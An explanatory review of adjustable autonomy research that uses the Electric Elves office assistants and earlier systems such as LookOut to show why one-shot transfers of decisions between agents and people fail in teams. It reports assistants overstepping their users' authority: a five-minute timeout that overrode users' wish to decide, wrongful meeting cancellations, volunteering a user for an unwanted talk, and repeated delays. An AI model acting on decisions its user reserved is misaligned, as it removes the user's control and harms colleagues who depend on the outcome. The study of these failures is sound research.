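# One-shot transfers of control between agents and people: why they fail in teams and what was proposed instead

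## How agents and people share decisions in a team

In adjustable autonomy, a software agent varies how much it decides alone and how much it leaves to others, usually people. An agent here is a program that tracks some part of the world and acts in it for somebody, for example by booking rooms, answering invitations or moving appointments. The user could make some of these decisions better than the agent, but is often busy or out of reach. Researchers study when the agent should make a decision itself and when it should pass the decision on.

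Early systems usually chose only once, for each decision, whether the agent or a person would make it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argued that a single choice can fail badly when the agent and its user belong to a team, because other people's time then depends on the decision. They had seen this happen in the Electric Elves, a project that gave a research group at the University of Southern California a team of agents as office assistants.

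The same problem now arises for assistants that run on language models. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks for confirmation too often, it is of little use, and if it acts too independently, it may do things the user never wanted. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person who is only available some of the time. The model has separate penalties for interrupting that person, for the time an answer takes and for the delay to the task.

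### The meeting example

Suppose five people have a meeting at three o'clock, and each has an assistant program that can read its user's calendar, roughly estimate where the user is, and exchange messages with the other four assistants. At five minutes to three, one user is still in another building. That user's assistant must tell the colleagues whether its user will be on time.

The five attendees and their assistants form a team. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe explains what makes a team with an example from earlier work: drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate using signs but are not a team, whereas drivers in a convoy are, because they cooperate to reach a shared goal. What a team does together is a joint activity. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues set two conditions for joint activity. The participants must intend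 to work together, and what each does must depend on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms, for example, do not meet these conditions. Klein and colleagues also hold that participants have a duty to tell the others if they intend to drop out. In the meeting example, the assistant takes on that duty for its user.

Each member's part in the joint activity is called a role. The assistant's role is to make sure that its user arrives at the scheduled time. A coordination constraint is a requirement that links the roles, in this case that all five people arrive together. Other joint activities may require that one task finish before the next begins, or that the members' combined spending stay under a limit.

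Miscoordination is the breaking of such a constraint, as when four people sit in a meeting room waiting for a fifth who will not come. Silence alone can cause it. Tambe reports a case from a military training simulation in which a company of helicopters halted while one scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report because the plan they were following had no step for a missing report.

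### What a team adds

A transfer of control gives the right to make a particular decision to a person or another agent, or takes it back. When the assistant asks its user "Will you be there at three?" and lets the reply decide the matter, it has transferred control of that decision. The recipient can be someone outside the team, such as a secretary who knows the user's plans and could decide just as well. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agent has no guarantee of when a reply will come or how good it will be. If the agent sent the request by email, it may not be able to tell whether the user has read it.

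Work on a single agent and a single user had two conflicting aims. The agent should make sure that whoever is best placed makes the decision, which is often the user, but it should also interrupt the user as little as possible. It therefore can't ask the user about every decision or make every decision itself. An early paper from the same group, *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000), described adjustable autonomy as a continuous range from complete dependence on people to complete control by the system. According to the paper, an assistant fixed at the dependent end would overwhelm its user with requests to confirm trivial decisions.

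In a team, the assistant also aims to keep everyone coordinated. If it helps only its own user and that user is slow to reply, the delay mostly affects that user. In the meeting example, a delay also affects four other people, who can't hurry the answer along. The need for a prompt answer is a reason for the assistant to decide by itself. But a prompt answer that is wrong also disrupts coordination, which is a reason to ask the person who knows.

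### One-shot transfers and how they fail

In a one-shot transfer, an agent chooses either to make a decision itself or to hand it to a person. The choice is final, and the agent has no plan for what to do if the person does not answer. Scerri and colleagues write the two options as A, for the agent, and H, for the human. Under A, the assistant decides with whatever information it has. Under H, it asks the user and waits as long as the user takes to answer. An assistant that asks, waits five minutes and then decides for itself has transferred control twice, so it is not following a one-shot rule.

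Either option can go wrong at five minutes to three. Suppose the assistant asks, but the user is on the stairs with a phone in a bag, or in a lift with no signal, and does not see the message. At three o'clock the colleagues are in the room, and their own assistants have nothing to tell them because the user's assistant, which could end the wait, is still waiting for a reply. Asking may have been right given what the assistant could observe at the time, but the rule does not specify what to do if the user doesn't answer.

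If the assistant acts alone, the colleagues are sure to get an answer, but the assistant knows less than the user does. Suppose it can observe that the user is in another building but not that the user is already walking over. It tells the colleagues that the user will not attend, they cancel the meeting, and the user arrives at one minute to three to find an empty room. The assistant could also make the opposite error and promise that the user will be on time, leaving the colleagues to wait for somebody who is still in another meeting.

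### Putting a price on the choice

To decide whether an agent should ask the user or act on its own, a designer needs to estimate several quantities, including how likely the user is to reply and how soon. Another is decision quality, the expected value of the decision a given person or agent would make, taking into account the harm from errors. Decision quality can change with time, so it is sometimes better to delay the question. For example, a user can judge much better at 2:55 than at noon whether a three o'clock plan is realistic.

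Wait cost is what the team loses while a decision remains open, as a function of time. Scerri and colleagues assume that it never falls over time and that it stops growing at some deadline, when the damage is complete. For a meeting, it is small in the morning and rises quickly once people are in the room. It is also higher for larger meetings.

Besides asking the user or deciding for itself, the assistant can change the constraint. This is called a coordination change, and an example is postponing the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time. If the assistant does this at three o'clock, the team is back where it was at a quarter to three, when an open question did little harm. Postponing disrupts everyone's schedule, but how much varies a good deal. Scerri and colleagues contrast a small informal meeting between colleagues with a full lecture room at five o'clock on a Friday. A postponement doesn't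 make the user more likely to see the message, and only reduces the harm from a lack of response for a while.

Expected utility is the standard way to combine such estimates. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Under the theory, the act to choose is the one with the highest expected utility.

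Here is the calculation for the meeting, with invented figures. Suppose that a correct announcement is worth 10 and a wrong one −20, and that the assistant's guess is right 70% of the time. Acting alone then has an expected utility of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

Asking costs 1 for the interruption. To keep to two outcomes, suppose that the user either replies correctly almost at once, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9, or does not reply at all. In that case the colleagues' wasted time costs 15, and the total is −16. If the chance of a reply is 80%, asking has an expected utility of

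0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−16) = 4,

and the assistant should ask. If the user is on the move and the chance of a reply is only 50%, the same sum gives −3.5, and the assistant should act alone. The two options are equally good when the chance of a reply is 68%.

The result depends on counting the colleagues' time. Without the 15 for their time, the only loss from an unanswered question is the interruption, so even with a 50% chance of a reply, asking scores 4 and acting alone scores 1. An assistant that considered only its own user's convenience would therefore ask, and half the time it would leave four people waiting.

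The values assigned to outcomes must have the right relative sizes as well as the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, by 4.4 to 4. So a designer has to decide how much worse a wrongly cancelled meeting is than ten wasted minutes. This is harder in a team, because one person loses the minutes and the cancelled meeting may matter most to another. According to the encyclopedia, if utility measures only what each person prefers, there is no clear way to compare one person's loss with someone else's. Any wait cost for a whole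 team requires such a comparison, and the designer has to make it by judgement.

### Choices that unfold over time

The calculation so far assumes that once the assistant asks, it waits for a reply without limit. Suppose instead that it asks at five to three and makes the announcement itself if it has no reply by three. By then the colleagues have come to the room without any word, which lowers the value by, say, 3. With a 50% chance of a reply, this plan is worth 0.5 × 9 for the case in which the user answers, plus 0.5 × (1 − 1 − 3) for the case in which the assistant must rely on its own guess. The total is 3, which is better than acting alone at once (1) or asking and waiting without limit (−3.5). A planned sequence of this kind is called a transfer-of-control strategy. With more steps, including postponements, there are soon too many possible sequences to compare by hand.

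A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, from which a computer can work out the best action in every situation. Its states describe the situations that can arise. In the meeting example, they include the time, the user's location, who has control of the decision and whether a reply has come. Its actions are what the agent can do in a state, such as ask, wait, postpone or announce. Its probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, for instance that a question at five to three brings an answer before three. Its rewards assign a gain or loss to each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. One way to find it is to work backwards. At three o'clock with no reply, the best remaining action in the example is to announce, which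 is worth 1, and that figure is then used to calculate the value of asking five minutes earlier. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything in the past that still matters. If a third postponement annoys people more than the first did, the state has to include the number of postponements so far. Scerri and colleagues chose MDPs because they represent gains, losses and uncertainty explicitly and look ahead over whole sequences of actions. The resulting policy is the best available only if the estimates behind it are right, including the estimate of how likely a particular person is to answer a message at five to three.

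## LookOut and other early systems: why they handed over control only once

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a detailed rule for when LookOut, a prototype calendar assistant at Microsoft Research, should act for its user and when it should ask first. Interface designers at the time disagreed about whether to build programs that act for users or to improve the menus and displays that users operate directly. LookOut combined the two approaches. In slides for a 2026 university course, Mutlu still calls the paper the foundational framework for systems that offer help without waiting for a request.

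### What LookOut did

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When the user opened a message that proposed a meeting, LookOut could work out the date and time, open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It interpreted words like "tomorrow" relative to the day the sender wrote the message. If it couldn't find a definite time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. This saved the user a few steps, such as opening the calendar, finding the day and typing the subject. Even when the guess was wrong, the user ended up near the right place in the calendar.

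LookOut also had to judge whether the user wanted this help, since many messages have nothing to do with appointments. It estimated the probability with a text classifier, a program that learns from sorted examples how to sort new ones. The developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning during use, because LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

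### Acting, asking or doing nothing

LookOut had three options when a message came up. It could prepare the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for a user who wants to schedule something and one for a user who does not. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
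|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0.4 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.6 | 1 |

An unwanted appointment window scores low because it covers what the user is reading and takes a moment to close. A question is a minor inconvenience whether or not the user wants the window. Horvitz expects that asking first is usually better than acting on a wrong guess and worse than acting on a right one.

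If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, the expected utilities are

acting: 1 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p

asking: 0.9 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

doing nothing: 0.6 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p.

With these figures, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. Doing nothing and asking are both worth 0.84 at the first threshold, and asking and acting are both worth 0.88 at the second. The program then only needs to compare p with the two thresholds each time a message opens.

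If LookOut could not ask, it would need only one threshold, between doing nothing and acting. Let h be the harm of an unwanted appointment compared with doing nothing, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and let b be the benefit of a wanted one, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, that is, when p is above h / (h + b), or 0.6. At p = 0.6, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.76, while asking is worth 0.86. Asking has its largest advantage over the better of the other two options at this point.

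The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more disruptive if the user is concentrating on something else. If the value of an unwanted appointment falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the threshold between asking and acting rises from 0.8 to 0.875. If the user is in a hurry, a failure to help is worse, and LookOut should step in at a lower probability. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about utilities.

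*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) looks more closely at the cost of interrupting someone, which includes both the distraction and the part of the screen that an alert covers. It assigns a cost to each combination of an alert and a state of attention, and weights the costs by the probability of each state. If the cost of an alert is 5 when the user is concentrating and 1 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that the user is concentrating, the expected cost is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. Scerri and colleagues cite this work for the rule of handing over a decision whenever doing so has the higher expected utility.

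LookOut also had to time its offer. The developers measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut waited about that long before making its offer. An offer that came too early distracted the user, and one that came too late was less useful to that same user.

### When the user did not answer

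In the version of LookOut with an animated character, the character asked its question and waited. If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help, and it stayed longer if LookOut picked up a "hmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when somebody is too busy even to reply. The user could always call it back by clicking an icon.

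The time-out complicates the description of LookOut as a one-shot system. Scerri and colleagues count a choice not to act as a decision by the agent. By that count, LookOut first gave the decision to the user and then, if the user didn't respond, took it back and decided to do nothing. But the time-out doesn't affect how the thresholds are calculated. The calculation gives asking one value if the user wants help and another if not, and neither value depends on whether or when the user answers.

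For LookOut, the omission did little harm, because an unanswered question only slightly inconvenienced the user and affected no one else. Suppose the user wants an appointment, ignores the question and later makes the appointment by hand. The interruption makes this result slightly worse than if LookOut had done nothing, say 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the user does not want an appointment, an ignored question is worth 0.8, as before. At p = 0.6, an unanswered question is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, compared with 0.76 for doing nothing.

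### Rules based on uncertainty, harm and ability

Other designers used simpler tests. According to Scerri and colleagues, Gunderson and Martin proposed in 1999 that an agent should give up control whenever its uncertainty is high. Their simulations of repair robots in *The effects of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot domain* (2000) give some idea of why. The robots faced faulty sensor readings, outside events, and failures of movement and of the gripper, and even low levels of uncertainty had a significant effect on whether they reached their goals. But the different kinds of uncertainty affected success in fundamentally different ways, and repeated attempts helped a good deal. A robot that may drop a part can often pick it up again, so uncertainty about a single step is not always a reason to give up control.

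When p is neither high nor low, LookOut asks the user. This middle band resembles an uncertainty rule, but its thresholds depend on what is at stake. A rule based only on uncertainty would treat a 70% guess about somebody's lunch order the same as a 70% guess about whether to cancel a meeting.

Under another rule, the agent hands over control if its mistake could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues attribute this rule to Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. That paper does not state it as a rule, but its main example fits. A rover can cross safe and uninteresting ground by itself, while a crew member may want to take over where the ground is treacherous or worth a closer look. Dorais and colleagues also argue that a system that can call on a person for help is simpler to design than one that must handle every situation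 alone. The risk of harm can also justify leaving some control with the machine. When a crew member is driving, the rover's software should prevent the driver from accidentally draining the batteries or overturning the vehicle.

The designers in the Mars work had to allow for slow replies, but they could predict the delays. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, which is too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover over long distances. Dorais and colleagues also describe a simulation of a spacecraft going into orbit around Saturn. The main engine overheated as it started, and the control software shut it down. The spacecraft then risked flying past the planet and was too far from Earth to wait for a command, so the software started a backup engine that it had prepared in advance. Designers can assign such a decision to the software from the start when they know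 that no answer can arrive in time, but they can't decide beforehand who should make it when an office worker may answer in ten seconds or not at all.

Finally, an agent may hand over a decision because it cannot make it. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a planning assistant from the University of Rochester that helped a manager route trains between cities on a map. The paper calls it a mixed-initiative system, meaning that the person and the program converse on roughly equal terms and each does what it does best. The designers deliberately gave it a weak route planner so that the manager would have to step in, although a perfect one would have been easy to build for such a small map. The planner could only plan stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it chose among possible paths at random.

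In one recorded conversation, the manager wants to send a train from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the system asks for a route. The manager suggests going via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The system draws a route that also passes through Cincinnati and reports that construction is delaying traffic there. The manager then reroutes the train via Charleston and Buffalo. Control passes back and forth many times during the conversation, and Ferguson and colleagues consider this kind of dialogue far more flexible than one-shot transactions. But the system depended on the manager to supply a route when it asked for one.

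The design also assumed that the manager would stay involved throughout. Ferguson and colleagues had analysed an hour of conversation between people solving problems together. Only 23% of the utterances suggested a course of action, while 25% evaluated or compared options, 13% established facts, and 13% checked that the other person had understood. They concluded that a planner that takes a complete goal and works on it alone would be a poor assistant, because people's goals change as they see the plan develop.

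### A person at hand and mistakes that were easy to undo

These systems mostly asked someone who was already there. LookOut asked just after the user opened a message, so the user was probably still looking at the screen. The manager using TRAINS-95 was already talking with it. One of the control systems that Dorais and colleagues describe managed the flow of oxygen and carbon dioxide for 73 days while four people lived in a sealed chamber. It sometimes needed laboratory results that its sensors could not supply, and it asked the engineers running the test for them.

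Earlier work commonly assumed that people would reply promptly, according to Scerri and colleagues. They write that research on mixed-initiative decisions treats the person as continually available and often involves little time pressure. They found the same assumption in work on remote-controlled robots that ask people for help with perception or reasoning. Some earlier research involved several agents. In one framework, agents divided votes among themselves to settle how much influence each would have over a decision, but the framework did not consider transferring control more than once.

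The early systems also had little reason to consider people who were waiting for the outcome. If LookOut's user took five minutes to reply, the sender of the email would hardly notice. The Mars base is a partial exception, since six crew members and several robots would have to work together. Dorais and colleagues have the crew and the planning software revise a joint plan each morning to coordinate this work. They do not discuss what a robot should do if a crew member fails to answer and the next person in the plan is waiting for the result.

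Mistakes were also easy to correct, at least in the two desktop systems. LookOut filled in a draft, which the user could edit or discard before saving. TRAINS-95 produced a plan as soon as it could and relied on the manager to criticise it. In both, the one person who could correct a wrong guess could see it on the screen. A wrongly cancelled meeting is harder to fix, because the other attendees may already have made new plans.

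Under these conditions a single choice was sound. If the answer comes before anything important has changed, the agent never has a reason to reconsider. A longer plan would add work for the designer and rarely change what the program did.

### LookOut with a cost for waiting

Scerri and colleagues tested this reasoning by putting LookOut's choice into their own model. They treated acting and doing nothing as two ways in which the agent decides for itself, and asking as a transfer to the user. They took the quality of the agent's decision from Horvitz's equations. With no cost for waiting, their model made the same choices as LookOut: the agent decides alone when its own decision is likely to be good, and otherwise asks. (The sentence in which they summarise this has "low" for the agent's decision quality where the argument requires "high".)

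They then fixed the probability that the user has the goal and increased the rate at which wait costs build up. The best choice now depended on that rate as well as on the probability. They concluded that Horvitz's method would need changes to work where wait costs are high, as they are in many teams.

The table's figures show how this can happen. At p = 0.7, asking is worth 0.87 and acting 0.82, so LookOut should ask. Suppose the user takes five minutes to reply on average, and each minute of delay causes other people a loss of 0.01. The expected loss from waiting is 0.05, which reduces the value of asking to 0.82, the same as acting. If the loss is 0.02 per minute, asking is worth only 0.77 and LookOut should act. Only the loss to other people has changed, while the classifier's estimate and the user's preferences are the same.

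The reanalysis is a calculation, not a test of LookOut in a team. It also compares only single choices, so the wait cost alone does not justify a sequence of transfers. A designer could subtract the expected wait cost from the value of asking and keep the rest of Horvitz's rule. The agent would then ask less often when other people are waiting, but it would still have no plan for what to do if nobody answers.

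## The first Electric Elves: endless waiting, a five-minute limit and four failures

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using the Electric Elves, a system of assistants that shared decisions with people while other people waited for the result. The group built the system for its own office, so the users were also the designers. *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes about 15 agents that ran day and night from 1 June 2000, except during repairs and improvements. Nine of the agents each represented one person, and the rest did supporting jobs, such as tracking visitors' flights and finding people with the right skills for a task.

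### An assistant for each user

Each user's assistant was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday worked out where its user was from the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. It could reach the user through a workstation, the handheld computer or a mobile phone. If the user was missing from a meeting or too far away to arrive on time, Friday sent the user a message asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It then passed the reply to the other attendees' Fridays, which told their own users.

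Friday therefore tended to ask people at bad moments, when they were not where the calendar said they should be and might be driving. LookOut, by contrast, asked people who were already at their screens.

Scerri and colleagues list four decisions that Friday had to make or hand over: whether the user would be on time for a meeting, whether the user was willing to take on an open role such as giving a talk, when to close the auction for such a role, and what to order for lunch. The decision about meetings came up most often and was the hardest. The group held an auction each week to choose a speaker for its research meeting. A bid stated whether the user was able to give the talk and whether the user was willing, and Friday could bid on the user's behalf. Lunch orders went to nearby restaurants by fax.

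### What STEAM did for the team

The agents coordinated using STEAM, a general model of teamwork. In *Agent Architectures for Flexible, Practical Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) based STEAM on the theory of joint intentions, in which team members commit to a shared goal and to telling each other when they find that it is finished or out of reach. *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, 2000) describes STEAM's three sets of rules. One set makes team members communicate so that they start and stop a joint plan together. Another makes them watch for failures and fill in for a member who drops out. The third weighs the benefit of a message against the drawbacks of sending it, so that the agents do not send too many.

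These rules are not tied to any particular task, so the developers did not have to write new coordination instructions for every activity. Tambe and colleagues estimated that, without the rules, a simulated helicopter evacuation with 11 agents and about 40 team plans could have required hundreds of separate instructions.

In the office, each meeting was a team plan. Friday acted on each user's preferences, while a separate program for each user applied STEAM's rules in the team's interests. If a user was going to miss a meeting, STEAM's rules ensured that the other attendees were told. If that user was supposed to lead the discussion, the programs also looked for a replacement. But Friday or the user still had to decide whether the user would attend, because STEAM could only pass on a decision that had already been made.

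### Learning what to do and whether to ask

Users differed in how much they wanted Friday to do alone, and the designers did not want to adjust each Friday by hand. They borrowed a method from CAP, a program that learned a user's habits in order to give advice on scheduling meetings (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994). Like CAP, Friday used C4.5, Quinlan's program for learning decision trees from examples. But while a user could ignore bad advice from CAP, Friday could act on a bad prediction before its user saw it.

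A decision tree is a series of tests that leads to an answer. For instance, a tree might test whether the user is in the building, then how many people are attending, and end at "delay by five minutes". To build a tree, C4.5 picks the test that best separates recorded cases with different answers. It splits the cases by that test and repeats this within each group until most of the cases in a group have the same answer. A new case then gets the most common answer in the group it falls into.

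Each Friday learned two trees. An action tree predicted what the user would choose, such as delaying the meeting, cancelling it, or announcing whether the user would attend. A permission tree predicted whether the user would let Friday take that action without asking.

During training, Friday suggested an action in a dialogue box that also gave the reason, listed alternatives and had a check-box for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. In their paper on the Barcelona trip, Scerri and colleagues report that the action tree used eleven attributes of the situation and the permission tree twelve. These included the user's seniority and current location, the time and place of the meeting, and the number of attendees. The predicted action was also an attribute, presumably the permission tree's twelfth. Tambe and colleagues also mention the rank of the most important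 attendee.

In normal use, Friday consulted both trees. If the permission tree returned yes, Friday carried out the action. Otherwise it asked the user and waited, which made the design a one-shot rule. The designers had deliberately included facts about the other attendees, but only as clues to what the user would choose. Those attendees gave no feedback, so the training data didn't record how a delay or a wrong decision affected them.

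### Promising tests

The early tests went well. Tambe and colleagues tested the predictions about autonomy on 58 real meetings from users' calendars. They split the meetings at random five times, each time using 36 for training and 22 for testing. Accuracy rose with more training examples, usually up to 91%, or 20 of the 22 test meetings. More than 36 examples brought no further improvement. For meetings of middling importance, users sometimes seemed to give inconsistent answers about whether Friday could act alone. Tambe and colleagues could not tell whether the users were inconsistent or the attributes left out something that mattered to them.

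The Barcelona paper describes a two-week trial with five people and gives results for two of the more experienced users. One user's Friday stopped making errors in choosing an action after the first 10 of 20 meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user tended to choose something different for each meeting, and that user's Friday was still making errors after 10 meetings. The second user did not let it decide anything alone, which seems cautious but made every decision depend on the user's reply.

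### From an endless wait to a five-minute limit

When Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Scerri and colleagues report that the other attendees wasted their time in the meeting room, waiting for word from the absent user's Friday that never came. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that users would not allow Friday to make certain decisions but were sometimes unavailable when those decisions came up.

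The training method made this problem easy to miss. Anyone filling in the check-box was able to answer Friday at that moment, so the examples showed when users wanted Friday to ask, but not what they wanted it to do if they could not reply.

The designers then set a five-minute limit. If the user had not replied by then, Friday took the action chosen by the action tree. In the notation for transfer-of-control strategies, this is H(5)A, or e(5)A for any decision maker e. This was no longer a one-shot transfer, but the sequence was fixed in advance and ended with Friday acting alone, however poor its decision was likely to be. It also overrode the users' instructions, since they had asked to make these decisions themselves.

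Scerri and colleagues report that performance improved. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues report in an earlier *Electric Elves* paper (2000) that Friday, acting on its own, correctly delayed meetings for users who were stuck on the road and could not respond. The system also made people more punctual. Users had found it easy to dismiss an ordinary reminder and arrive late anyway. When Friday asked whether they would attend, they usually said yes, and they felt obliged to arrive on time because their colleagues were then told.

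### The four failures

Once the group ran the system around the clock, it also produced what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures". They describe four.

Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues blame over-generalisation, meaning that Friday applied a rule learned from its training examples to a case the rule did not fit. If Friday's attributes included the rank of the most important attendee, as they did in the version that Tambe and colleagues tested, it could in principle have treated the director differently. But C4.5 uses an attribute only if it helps to separate the recorded cases, and probably few of those were meetings with the director.

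Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Its question had gone unanswered for the full five minutes, so it had to choose for itself.

Another Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other attendees.

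Finally, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. C4.5 had again learned too general a rule from a few examples. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday tried to ask first, but when the time ran out it had to follow the incorrect rule.

The table sorts these incidents, and the earlier endless wait, by what went wrong.

| Incident | User did not answer | Time limit forced a poor decision | Learned rule was too general | Friday did not plan ahead |
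|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues left waiting without limit | Yes | | | |
| Director's meeting cancelled | | | Yes | |
| Research meeting cancelled | Yes | Yes | | |
| Meeting delayed almost 50 times | | | | Yes |
| User volunteered for a talk | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The action tree must also have made a bad choice for the research meeting, but Scerri and colleagues do not say why.

### How much was due to the handover rule

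Scerri and colleagues concluded that rigid transfers of control do not work in a team. Giving control to the user permanently had failed, and so had taking it back after a fixed time when Friday could not make a good decision. They wanted Friday to consider the harm a risky decision could do, to give the user more time through delays that caused little disruption, and to plan ahead. They thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to do all this, but only with a very large amount of training data.

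Only the endless wait can be blamed entirely on a one-shot transfer. A more accurate action tree would not have helped, because Friday did not use the tree after asking the user.

The cancelled research meeting and the unwanted talk each required two faults, a user who did not answer and a bad decision by Friday afterwards. A safer action at the end of the five minutes would have been enough to prevent either. Scerri and colleagues suggest that Friday should have delayed the meeting to give the user more time to respond. For the research meeting this makes sense, since a short delay does less damage than a wrong cancellation and can be followed by another attempt to reach the user. (The calculation of when e(5)A is worse than a sequence with a delay belongs with the general model of such strategies.)

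For the talk, it would have been simpler for Friday to wait for hours, or not to bid. Bids could arrive over several days, and a missing bid did little harm. Some users never bid at all, and of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list between July and November 2000, one closed with only four bids. Delaying the research meeting would have been a poor solution, and Scerri and colleagues themselves judge that the harm of a delay outweighs its benefit when choosing a speaker. The mistake was to use the same five-minute limit for a decision that could wait and for one that kept people sitting in a meeting room.

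The cancelled meeting with the director has less to do with handovers. Pynadath and colleagues, writing while the group was still using C4.5, mention "one or two instances" in which agents cancelled meetings when the user would have preferred something else. They suggest this may be because C4.5 treats all errors as equally bad.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that in ten similar cases the user cancelled the meeting six times and delayed it four times. C4.5 predicts the more common choice, so Friday cancels. Now suppose that a wrong cancellation costs 20 and a wrong delay costs 5. The expected costs are

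cancelling: 0.4 × 20 = 8

delaying: 0.6 × 5 = 3.

Friday should delay the meeting, even though cancelling is more likely to be what the user wants. Cancelling has the lower expected harm only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Horvitz's method for LookOut already accounted for the harm from a wrong action. A similar one-shot rule that included the harm to colleagues might have prevented this failure by making Friday ask first, but it would not have helped if the user then failed to answer.

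More training data might not have been enough, although rules that are too general often improve with more examples and 58 meetings is a small number. The permission tree did not improve beyond 36 examples, which suggests that more data would not have fixed it. That test gives no direct evidence about the wrong choices of action, which were also involved in the bad cancellation and the unwanted talk. Important meetings are also rare, so examples of them would build up slowly, and users would have to put up with mistakes in the meantime. Even with plenty of examples, C4.5 would still not distinguish a serious error from a minor one unless the designers changed how it learned.

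The repeated delays are a different problem. Friday did not need an answer from its user, and each five-minute delay was correct according to the rule. But Friday made each decision without considering the earlier ones. After a delay, the user was still absent and the meeting was again about to start, so the same rule applied. None of the attributes named in the group's papers records how often Friday had already moved the meeting.

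Adding that number as an attribute might have stopped Friday after a few delays. But to choose well from the start, Friday would have had to compare one half-hour delay with six five-minute delays, including the annoyance caused by each new announcement, which it could not do with a tree that selected only the next action. This is the only published failure that clearly calls for planning a sequence, although it is a sequence of coordination changes rather than transfers of control.

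### Four incidents among more than a thousand meetings

Chalupsky and colleagues report that the system monitored 1,128 meetings. Of these, 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Two wrong cancellations would be fewer than 1% of the automatic changes, but this is not an error rate for the first design, because the total does not separate the meetings handled with decision trees from those handled by the system that replaced them. Scerri and colleagues also present the four failures as examples, not a complete list.

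The chosen incidents may also be unrepresentative. Tambe and Pynadath both used the system and wrote the papers about it, so they could examine what their own Fridays had done and explain it in detail, which an ordinary office worker could not. They also had a reason to pick failures that their new method could solve. A dramatic mistake is easier to remember than five wasted minutes, so the list probably leaves out many small inconveniences to colleagues.

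Even so, the incidents revealed something that the early tests had missed, because an unnecessary question and an unauthorised cancellation each count as one error in the 91% accuracy figure, whatever their consequences. The endless wait is also convincing without statistics, because it follows from the rule and will happen again whenever a user cannot reply. Measuring how often it happens would require a record of unanswered requests.

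The causes of the wrong decisions are less certain. The group could have separated them by replaying the same cases with one change at a time, such as accounting for the harm from errors but keeping the five-minute limit, or keeping the decision trees but allowing more time for a reply. Instead, the redesign replaced the trees, accounted for harm to the team and introduced planned delays all at once. Any improvement over the first system could therefore come from better estimates of harm as well as from more flexible transfers of control.

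## Planned sequences of handovers and delays

After these failures, Scerri and colleagues developed a general method for comparing transfer-of-control strategies. They define a strategy as a preplanned, conditional sequence of transfers of control and coordination changes, such as postponements. The agent follows the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

A strategy lets the agent use a decision maker who would be too risky to rely on alone. For example, the agent can first give the decision to a user who knows the answer but is often out of reach, because it can take the decision back before the delay does serious harm.

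### Notation

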